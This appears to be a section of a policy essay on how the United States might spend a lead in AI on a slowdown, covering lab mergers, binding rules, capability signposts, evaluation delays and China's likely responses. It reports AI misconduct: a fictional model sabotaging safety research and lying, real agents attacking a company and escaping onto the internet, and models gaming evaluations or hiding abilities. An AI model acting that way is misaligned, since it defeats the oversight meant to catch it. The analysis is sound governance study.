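The most detailed account of a merger is fictional. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, the United States races in one ending and slows down in the other. The authors call it a forecast and do not recommend the choices in either ending as a plan, although they think slowing down is better than racing.

In September 2027 OpenBrain, an invented American lab, is two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, appears to be sabotaging safety research. After an employee leaks the evidence, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up a committee of officials and executives, which votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. They prove that Agent-4 has been lying and shut it down.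 The lab then trains Safer-1, which is much easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

This slowdown erases OpenBrain's lead. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the total American share at about 70%, but they assume OpenBrain doesn't get the other 20% because it is too scattered, too hard to secure or too important for other uses.

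The merger creates no new chips, but it raises OpenBrain's compute from about twice DeepCent's to five times as much. Under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's figures, its speed advantage over an equally capable DeepCent would rise from 1.4 to 2.2. OpenBrain could then keep pace with DeepCent at 45% of full speed, compared with 71% before the merger. Nobody knows whether that rule would still hold once AI systems did all the research.

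OpenBrain uses up its lead before the merger, while under a government contract, and the merged project uses its extra compute to win the next race rather than to slow down. By February 2028 the project's AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. The president considers a deal with China but decides to race. In April the project builds a superintelligence, although some staff beg for more time.

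The merger also meets little resistance. Company leaders accept token payments for their compute and do not sue, because they get places in the new project. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that if the executives resisted, a takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Lawsuits could then delay the merger, and the government would have to pay far more for the chips.

### Would a merged project slow down?

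A president would need to persuade the country to accept merging some of its most valuable companies, and beating China is a more persuasive reason than going slower. Forethought warns that a project founded to beat China would be politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Harris and Harris also propose a project that puts speed first. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

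The merger could use up part of the lead before any safety work began. Labs would have to combine their software, data centres and security rules, and their chips differ, since Google designs its own. *AI 2027* allows about a month for the American merger. It has China's companies merge more gradually, at first sharing only ideas while they finish their existing work. If a real merger stopped American research for three months, an independent rival would close three months of a seven-month lead. Safety research would stop too, so most of that delay would be wasted.

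Some researchers would probably leave. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House drops the idea of replacing OpenBrain's chief executive after intense protests from employees. Real researchers might object to losing the value of their shares or to working on a project with military aims. Nobody has a good estimate of how many would leave. A slowdown could still work without some capability researchers if they did not join foreign labs, but it would be much less effective if experienced safety researchers left because they distrusted the new managers.

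A merger would also leave fewer independent experts to check whether a model is safe. Competing labs have the expertise to check each other's systems and a commercial reason to expose bad practice. After a merger, the people who claimed that a model was safe might be the only ones able to test it properly. In *AI 2027*, AI systems write most of the argument that the first superintelligence is safe, and no other American lab has a comparable model to check it with. Outside evaluators could do some of this testing, but only if the project gave them access.

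### Two assessments, by Forethought and MIRI

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging all Western AGI development into one project would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is unsure how the merger would affect the race with China. Pooled compute might extend the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but bureaucracy and weaker innovation could shorten it, and China might merge its own labs in response.

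Forethought would view a merger more favorably if the government could secure one project well enough but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain competing labs. A merger would also look better if China lacked the compute to respond, or if somebody designed limits on the project that would hold once it was powerful. Forethought has not yet seen convincing limits of this kind.

Forethought's view also depends on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which it puts below 10%, while Gan's calculations start from a 75% risk of losing control. Anyone who accepts the higher figure has more reason to tolerate concentrated power in return for a reliable way to stop AI development. Forethought adds that how well a government runs its policy matters more than whether there is one project or several. A government that would run a merged project badly would probably regulate separate labs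 badly too.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is more critical. It describes a "US National Project" that races to build superintelligence and gain unilateral control over AI worldwide. The project must stay ahead of other countries, avoid war, keep advanced AI from terrorists and overcome any limits in hardware or software. It must also avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent an authoritarian seizure of power. If each of these seven conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, there would be only a 21% chance that all of them held. The 80% is illustrative, and in practice some of the conditions would tend to hold or fail together.

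The MIRI team also compares the national project with today's light regulation. It judges that the project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. On this view, consolidation alone would not reduce the main risk that a slowdown is meant to address.

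A project that intended to spend its lead on safety would not have to meet all seven conditions. For example, it would not need a decisive advantage over other countries, and giving up that aim might reduce the danger of war. The MIRI team prefers an international halt and does not endorse a national project, but it accepts that such a project could switch quickly to a halt if continuing seemed too dangerous. The team's open research questions include how the project would recognise that moment.

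### What could bind the project to spend its lead?

In *AI 2027*, the merged project's whole committee must approve changes to the AI's goals, and every member can read the records of how the others use the models. But the project has no rule limiting the pace of development, which is the rule that matters most for a slowdown, so the president can choose to race without breaking any rules.

A founding law could set limits on the pace before the project had much power.

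| Commitment in the law | How it would restrain the project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of compute, such as at most 8% for capability research and at least 25% for safety | The project could not race without breaking the law | Managers could relabel capability research as safety work |
| A vote to continue | Each more capable model would need the approval of seven out of ten board members | The president might choose the members |
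| An expiry date | The project would lose its authority to train stronger models unless Congress renewed it | Congress might renew it routinely |
| Separate control of the chips | Another agency would run the data centres and could limit them to existing models | Both agencies would answer to the president |
| An outside estimate of the lead | Managers could not justify racing by exaggerating China's progress | Good estimates need secret intelligence |

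The voting rule would make a large difference to whether the project slows down. In *AI 2027* the ten-member committee has to vote to slow down, and if one member of the majority had changed sides, the vote would have been tied. If the project had needed seven votes to continue, any four members could have stopped it. An expiry date works similarly, because the project stops unless politicians agree to extend it.

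Forethought suggests a narrower project limited to safety testing and pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. Private companies would adapt the project's models and sell access to them, so the public could keep using AI products during a slowdown. But reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and already takes up much of American firms' compute. If companies could use it without limit, capabilities would keep growing outside the project, so the law would have to cap the companies' compute as well.

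None of these commitments would be completely secure. Congress could repeal them, and a president might ignore them in a crisis. Forethought points out that a company in a competitive market has to offer good products to survive, whereas a single project could abandon its promises and carry on. The courts might not help much, because they generally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered concrete harm. A lab that obeyed a cap could complain about a competitor that broke it, but after a merger there would be no such competitor.

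A treaty could offer more protection. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes draft founding terms for a project with several member countries. If the managers broke those terms, the other members could object and perhaps withdraw their support. A purely American project would have no partners with that power, unless Washington gave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a formal say in return for their chip controls.

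### Holding separate labs to the same pace

The government could instead leave the labs independent and put them all under the same limit. Forethought suggests that labs could be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. This would avoid the disruption of a merger and keep several teams that can check each other's work. The government would have to monitor more companies, though, and any of them might break the limit or challenge it in court. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that CAISI and industry set up a consortium to develop ways of verifying what AI chips are doing, and build a data centre whose use inspectors could fully verify. The same tools would help with a merged project, since its managers could mislabel research too.

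Separate labs would also need more compute in total than a merged project to keep up with China. Suppose five American labs each have 3.5 units of compute and a Chinese lab has one. To match the Chinese lab's speed, each American lab would use one unit, leaving 12.5 of their 17.5 units for safety and other work. A merged project would need only one unit and have 16.5 left, about a third more. The government could get much of this benefit without a merger if it let only one lab keep pace with China and held the others further back, but it would have to choose that lab.

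The advantage of merging depends heavily on what China does. If four Chinese labs of the same size pooled their compute, the merged American project would need four units to match them and would have 13.5 left. That is only slightly more than the separate labs had before China pooled anything. But the separate labs would be worse off, because none alone could match a Chinese project with four units. Merging therefore makes most sense if China is already merging its labs, and least sense if an American merger would prompt China to do the same.

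Common limits on separate labs look like the better place to start. They take less time to set up, and the government could still pool the labs' compute later if a lab cheated or China merged its own labs. Splitting one project back into several would be much harder, because the government would have to divide the project's staff and chips and decide who could keep its best model.

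## At what level of AI capability should the lead be spent?

Whether a government merges its labs or holds them all to a common limit, it has to decide how capable AI should become before the slowdown begins. It can use each month of its lead only once if its rival is independent and has the same top speed. A pause today would give researchers time to study today's models, but these may teach them little about the far stronger systems that follow. Gan's learn-then-replay policy, for example, works only if early lessons still apply to later systems. If the government waits for the stronger systems, researchers will have better AI assistants and more realistic dangers to study, but people may already have lost control of AI.

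### Five possible signposts

A signpost is a capability level, fixed in advance, at which the slowdown begins. The table lists five candidates in the order AI would probably reach them.

| Signpost | Reason to start there | Main weakness | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious real-world harm | Voters can see the danger | Harm depends on accidents as well as capability | Arguably passed |
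| AI that automates most coding | Labs can measure it easily | Coding is only one part of research | Passed at major labs, on Amodei's account |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | AI can now help with safety work, and its hidden aims start to matter | Estimates of the speed-up vary widely | Disputed |
| Least capable AI to which people could hand off safety research | Each month of the pause produces a lot of safety work | Nobody has a reliable test for it | Not reached |
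| Most capable AI that people can still control | Researchers get the strongest helpers | A small mistake could mean losing control | Unknown level |

A visible harm would probably win the most support for a slowdown, but it is a poor measure of capability. A weak model can do damage if a lab gives it too much access, and a strong model with the wrong aims might behave well until nobody can stop it. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one got onto the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The American government did not slow the labs down after either incident.

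The coding signpost probably comes too early. AI may write most of the code at major labs, but it can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reached this conclusion, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

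### The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen discuss the last two signposts in most detail, in the alignment roadmap that accompanies the *AI 2040* scenario. They wrote it for Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and is willing to stop for several of those months. They think it also fits a government that would regulate its labs as strictly as it could without losing to China, but would not sabotage Chinese projects. With a lead of about seven months, the United States is closer to this case than to Marsh's Plan B. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and warn that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it.

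The plan has four phases. During the first, preparation, AI is too weak to be a major danger or to help much with safety. The second begins when AI at least triples the speed of research labour, or can do almost everything a fairly senior research engineer at the lab did in early 2025. From then on the lab has to guard against scheming, in which an AI hides its aims and works against its developers. The lab keeps building stronger models during this phase and uses them for as much safety research as it can.

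The pause comes in the third phase, when AI reaches the handoff threshold. At this threshold, an AI has enough general ability to take over AI research and safety work, provided that researchers can also make it trustworthy and fix its particular weaknesses. The lab uses most of its lead on those two tasks. It then hands the work over to the AI, which begins the fourth phase, and keeps some of the lead so that the AI doesn't have to rush the development of its successors.

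Greenblatt and Larsen prefer this threshold to an earlier one because stronger assistants do more safety research per month, and to a later one because people have to understand the research before they can rely on it. Above the threshold, AI might produce results faster than people could check them, so the lab would take on more danger without learning much more. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny similarly argue in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that it is safest to defer to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy.

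Marsh would instead have the labs spend the lead only after building the most capable AI they can control. Above this control limit, an AI could get around the precautions, or the precautions would be too burdensome for its work to be worthwhile. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the control limit to be higher than the handoff threshold but are not sure. If it is lower, the labs will lose reliable control before any AI is good enough to take over the research. Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some of that danger in Plan C, since a company with a short lead needs its time for the handoff.

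The handoff threshold is also very uncertain. Larsen's 80% range puts it at the point where AI speeds up research by 5 to 100 times. It would be at the high end if AI became excellent at coding but stayed poor at the conceptual, hard-to-check research that much safety work requires. Labs could train AI directly for this kind of research and reach the threshold with less general ability, although the training might itself speed up takeoff.

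A handoff can also be partial. Redwood Research's post describes how a lab might let AI work without detailed checks on some tasks while people control the rest. *Types of Handoff to AIs* separates handing over decisions from handing over trust. A child king may still be the ruler, for example, but studying his adviser is the better way to predict what the kingdom will do. Greenblatt and Larsen expect people at real labs to stay formally in charge in a similar way while AI research becomes too fast for them to follow. A lab could then pass the handoff threshold without deciding to.

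### What would a longer lead change?

Greenblatt and Larsen say a project with a large lead could pause before the handoff threshold and still have enough time once it gets there. They consider such a lead unlikely in Plan C, but a government with the lead of one to three years that Greenblatt gives Plan B would have this option. It could pause first at the strongest model that its precautions clearly contain, and so take less risk on the way to the handoff.

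With more time, the government could also look for alternatives to a handoff. One is whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer so that human minds could work at the speed of AI. A very uncertain guess in the roadmap is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort with powerful AI. A three-year lead would barely be enough, and a seven-month lead clearly wouldn't be.

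Poor security can favour an earlier slowdown too. If Chinese progress depends mainly on leaked American models and ideas, going slower uses up almost none of the lead. In that case, the roadmap suggests that American labs go only as fast as China would by itself, then spend the lead at the handoff threshold. This is the drafting argument applied to timing, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would go alone.

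### Why a month contains more progress later

Suppose a rival works independently and follows the leader's path seven months behind. An "ordinary month" is the progress a lab makes in a month without AI speeding up its research. Suppose also that AI at a certain level triples the research speed of any lab that has built it.

When the leader reaches that level, it is seven months ahead of its rival at the ordinary pace of progress. The rival reaches the same level seven months later, but by then the leader, working at triple speed, has made another 21 months' worth of ordinary progress. The lead is still seven calendar months, but it now covers three times as much capability.

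But waiting doesn't give the leader a longer pause. If it stops as soon as it gets the speed-up, the rival is seven months of ordinary progress behind and needs seven months to catch up. If it stops seven months later, the rival is 21 months of ordinary progress behind but now moves at triple speed, so it still needs seven months.

The rival could catch up sooner if it used the leader's AI for its own research. Suppose the leader stops at the start of the speed-up but keeps selling its model, and the model triples the rival's speed as well. The rival would then close the gap in about 2.3 months instead of seven. Pacing might therefore require limits on who may use the best models for AI research.

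The leader's own mistakes become more dangerous. If it notices the signpost a month late, it goes too far by three months of progress at the ordinary pace instead of one, and a pause that lasts a month too long leaves it three such months behind.

A late pause produces more safety research. Safety research is harder to automate than AI research, so one rough estimate in the roadmap takes its speed-up to be the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. When AI makes research labour three times as fast, safety research is about 1.9 times as fast, and a seven-month pause produces 13.5 months' worth. At 15 times, the same pause would produce about 35 months' worth.

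The same estimate shows why the period before the pause is dangerous. If capabilities advance three times as fast and safety research only 1.9 times as fast, each step in capability gets about a third less safety work than before. If capabilities advance 15 times as fast, each step gets about two-thirds less. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because faster labour doesn't speed up overall progress by as much when experiments also need compute. Even so, a government can't judge a late signpost only by how much safety work the pause would produce.

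### Can anyone read the signposts in time?

METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. If a government had set its signpost at 40 hours, roughly a working week, this test couldn't have shown whether a model had passed it.

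OpenAI's safety framework has a Critical level for hacking ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. That was about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below. The classification came before the release, so the threshold did give advance warning. But OpenAI responded with safeguards and restricted access, and began releasing the model two days after the confirmation. Hacking ability is also a poor guide to whether an AI can do safety research.

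Anthropic has a more relevant threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, which roughly means doubling the pace of progress. METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

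The estimate has several weaknesses. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but its researchers disagreed among themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

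McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details would help other developers go faster. That is a serious concern for a country trying to protect its lead, but the redactions make the signpost harder for outsiders to check. A government could avoid this conflict by giving its own evaluators the full evidence. They would need it because, as thezvi points out, released models alone don't clearly show the acceleration.

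The answer also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on 5 November, almost four months later. If AI progress were running at twice its old pace, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

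Forecasts can't easily make up for slow measurements. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### Models that recognise tests, and people who move thresholds

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Redwood Research's *Sonnet 4.5's eval gaming seriously undermines alignment evals* (2025) raised this problem about an earlier Claude model. If a scheming model hid its abilities, the slowdown would start too late, and if it pretended to be aligned, the slowdown would end too early.

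Labs can reduce the problem by measuring how models perform in real work, where doing badly on purpose would also make them less useful. They can also test whether a model trying its hardest could get past their precautions, which requires estimating the model's abilities but not judging its aims. The handoff depends on tests of alignment, which are much harder to trust.

People also have reasons to misread a signpost. When METR published its findings, Anthropic was planning to go public within weeks, and a finding that it had to slow down could have cost its investors a lot of money. A government racing China would be under similar pressure. It might not have to distort the evidence, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would let it argue either that AI had crossed a twofold threshold or that it had not.

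It would help to decide beforehand how to handle uncertainty in the estimate. If the slowdown began when the top of the estimated range reached two, METR's result would trigger it. If it began only when the bottom reached two, the labs could continue, perhaps far past the intended level. The first rule risks spending the lead on a false alarm, but that mistake is easier to correct than starting too late, because the government can end the slowdown when better evidence arrives.

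Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that capability thresholds are the right tool for now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing risk is immature. He prefers caps on research compute, which can begin on a fixed date. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities, although they must also check how labs use them.

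### Spending the lead in instalments

A government doesn't have to spend its whole lead at one level of capability. Kokotajlo expects repeated halts, which is a reason to save some time for later. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he adds that AI's basic design may change more than once, and that safety methods that work for one design may fail for the next. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have also proposed successive thresholds, with new safeguards before AI systems cross each one.

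Waiting periods would spend the lead in instalments more automatically. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that a significantly stronger model should not help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's team estimates that if this rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

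If China's speed doesn't depend on American work, that delay would use most or all of the five months the United States could spend after keeping a reserve. If half of that speed does, the delay would use only about 1.75 to 2.5 months. The delay would grow as AI did more of the research, so the government wouldn't have to identify the exact month when takeoff began, but it would still have to decide which models were strong enough for the rule to apply.

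Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to it throughout takeoff, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later, respectively. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In Lifland's model, this six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A government that counted the postponement as six weeks of its lead would greatly overestimate the delay.

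The larger disagreement is whether to wait for a signpost at all. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as he could without losing. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, so he thinks a national lead is far too short to make the risk very small.

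That plan uses the lead for diplomacy first, while the roadmap saves it for the handoff. If an independent China kept working through three months of failed talks, a seven-month lead would shrink to four. If two of those months were held in reserve, researchers would have two left at the handoff threshold.

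## How might China respond, and how does the slowdown end?

How much time Washington gets for diplomacy or safety research depends on what Beijing does meanwhile. The formulas for the length of a slowdown assume that China advances at a predictable speed, but Chinese leaders could speed up, slow down, attack the American project or propose a deal. Their choice would depend largely on what they thought Washington wanted.

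| Chinese response | What Beijing would have to believe about American aims | Effect on the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Race harder | The slowdown is fake or brief, and Washington still means to dominate | The lead runs out sooner |
| Steal more | American labs are hiding their best work and will never share it | The lead in models could disappear in a day |
| Sabotage the American project | Washington is close to an advantage China could never reverse, or to losing control of its AI | More delay, if the United States doesn't retaliate |
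| Threaten force | The same, but Washington would back down if it knew the price | The project stops, or a crisis begins |
| Slow down too | Washington fears the technology itself and is really holding back | The lead lasts longer |
| Seek a deal | Washington would accept limits that China can check | An agreement replaces the unilateral slowdown |

### What Chinese officials and experts say

Public reactions in China have been suspicious. Four days after Amodei called for pacing, Qi quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua in the state-run Global Times. Ma thinks American companies want to stop competitors from catching up. He predicts that "No company will actually slow down" and says each wants the others to do so while it keeps running. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thinks talk of runaway AI is a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not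 given them an overwhelming edge.

These are trade and industry specialists whom a state newspaper chose to quote, so their comments are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. They were also discussing a proposal from companies, and a legal cap on research compute would be harder to dismiss, especially if outsiders could check it.

American statements give the suspicious reading some support. Amodei called for both pacing and tighter chip controls, and Anthropic describes America's task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". The officials who oppose a slowdown also talk about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said staying ahead was important. Someone in Beijing could reasonably conclude that both camps want to keep America ahead of China.

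The Chinese government's position leaves more room for talks. Asked about the slowdown debate, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for all parties to develop AI openly and warned that confrontation and "vicious competition" would harm global governance. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, wants the major economies to coordinate. Neither offers to limit Chinese labs or threatens sabotage or force. The arguments for expecting sabotage or force come mainly from Western strategists.

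Some people think China would slow down too. In the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technologist Graylin calls the belief that China would race on "complete BS". His view is somewhat plausible because China is interested in using AI throughout its economy rather than reaching AGI first. But it would be hard to tell whether Beijing had chosen to slow down. If Chinese labs depend on American work, they would slow down anyway because they would have less to copy, and Washington could mistake that for goodwill.

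A slowdown makes espionage more tempting for China, because fewer new models reach the public and the unreleased ones become more interesting. But if spies found that American labs really had cut their research, that would reassure Beijing.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

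The argument is that superintelligence could help its owner find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops retaliation. The owner would then have a "strategic monopoly", leaving every other state at its mercy. If the project lost control of its AI, the other states would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

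They must also be able to stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, with options ranging from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If each state knows that its rivals can and will do this, none gains by trying. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside.

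Each step is open to challenge. Beijing would first have to recognise the threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a probability of about 70% to the premise that depends on this recognition. It predicts that China's understanding of AI will grow greatly, but notes that the Chinese establishment may find talk of a decisive strategic advantage too futuristic. If the next premise, that China would then act, were also 70% likely, the chance of both would be 49%.

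The military threat may be overstated as well. IAPS notes that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and doubts that even an AI-assisted attack would disable every weapon. Dozens of warheads might survive, and the victim would probably launch them. If China were confident it could still retaliate, it would have less reason to attack an American data centre.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer line to enforce, because a missile launch is a distinct event. AI research advances gradually, and partly through ideas that satellites can't detect. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only give a wide range for the speed-up in AI progress, and Chinese intelligence would usually have less information. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task, but setting thresholds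 for escalation as much messier.

An attack might not end the project either. The United States has many data centres, and a lab that lost one could move its work to another. China would have risked war to delay the project by perhaps a few months, and the United States would have a new reason to hurry.

### Does a slowed project provoke less than a racing one?

Beijing's choice can be put as a rough inequality. Let p be the chance that the American project, left alone, eventually leads to China's subjugation or a global catastrophe. Let q be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, D the harm to China, and C the expected cost of American retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for Beijing if

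p × q × D > C.

If D is 100, C is 20 and sabotage has an even chance of working, Beijing gains from it when p is above 40%, so a slowdown that cut p from 50% to 30% would remove the reason to attack. These numbers are illustrative, but the inequality helps separate the ways an American slowdown might affect Beijing's decision.

A slowdown lowers p only if it changes how Beijing expects the project to end. A year of safety work might make a catastrophe less likely, which is good for China too. But successful alignment would also give Washington a superintelligence that obeys it, which China also has reason to fear. If Chinese leaders thought Washington was pausing to dominate more safely, they might consider the slowed project as threatening as a racing one.

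If stronger defences at American data centres were about to halve q, the chance that sabotage works, a later attack would be worthwhile for Beijing only if p were above 80%. Beijing might therefore prefer to attack before the defences were in place. Plan B calls for better security before the slowdown, so the preparation could be the most provocative part of the plan. A merger of the labs under the president would add to the impression that Washington was mobilising.

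A slowed American programme should therefore provoke China less than a racing one, if China can see that it is slow and has some say in what follows. Longer delays before releases wouldn't reassure China, because labs could keep advancing in private. A cap on research compute would be better, but satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. To verify the cap, China would need American records it could trust or its own inspectors.

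### The sabotage plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project explored American sabotage of China in a supplement to *AI 2040*, where "Plan B" means fighting China. *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary by the business consultant Ryuta Hamamoto (2026), describes a president who announces an American-led coalition and offers its members access to frontier AI. Countries that refuse to join "will become our adversaries". The president takes control of a single project that combines the major American labs.

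Other governments ask how they could verify that the United States is following its own rules. They get no satisfactory answer, because Washington won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The United States and China move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, each afraid that the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI and escalating towards war.

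The scenario expresses "complicated feelings" about the plan. It suggests that a good version might achieve a longer slowdown than a lab could by using up its own lead, but it describes the risk of war as high. It also raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would keep all the dangers of a race and add early conflict and more concentrated power.

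Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that could seize power. The last column gives the range of five authors' views on how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
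|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate American labs, no sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

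Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Taken at face value, the figures are weak support for sabotage. By these estimates, physical attacks would make takeoff twice as long as domestic regulation would, but they would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by only five percentage points and would not raise the chance of a great future.

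Much also depends on whether a later deal follows. In this comparison, moving from domestic regulation to a verified agreement raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 27 percentage points. If domestic regulation had a one-in-five chance of leading to such an agreement, it would gain about five points and match sabotage without requiring attacks. This estimate is somewhat generous, since a later deal would probably work less well than one from 2029, and Lifland's figure for domestic regulation may already include some chance of a deal. Sabotage, though, would presumably make any agreement harder to reach.

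### When the lead is gone

Once China has nearly caught up, Washington has the same four ways out that Marsh lists for a race: hand off to AI, impose its will on China, fight, or reach a late deal.

The plan is to end the slowdown with a handoff if the safety work succeeds. But China's progress sets the deadline, which may arrive before researchers know whether to trust their AI. Marsh thinks racing to superintelligence and handing off would probably lead to an AI takeover. Months of safety work should reduce that risk, but nobody can say by how much. A handoff also makes a later deal with China less likely, since American leaders would be promising to limit the behavior of systems they might no longer control.

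A government needs an overwhelming advantage to impose its will on China, and it no longer has one after spending its lead. It could try to rebuild the lead with its extra chips, but that means racing again, with China alert to the danger. If some of China's nuclear weapons would survive any attack, even a large lead in AI might not be enough to dictate terms.

The blogger Gwern asks what the winner of an AI race would do next. He argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked themselves the same question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Their success in building the bomb made other countries want one, above all the Soviet Union. Gwern calls a plan to ask the AI for a way out "an unserious response".

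War is the worst of the four and could begin without either side choosing it, perhaps because one government mistook a data centre failure for sabotage. War would also threaten Taiwan, where American labs get most of their chips. Marsh expects that even sabotage short of war would gain much less time than a deal.

The remaining option is a late agreement, but the stakes would be higher, there would be more chips to trace, and Marsh expects each side to know less about the other by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace the others through the records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. If the world's compute doubled every year and the hidden share stayed at 1.5%, a two-year delay would quadruple the amount of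 hidden compute. The hidden share would probably also grow as Chinese factories made more of China's chips, because Washington can't demand those factories' records.

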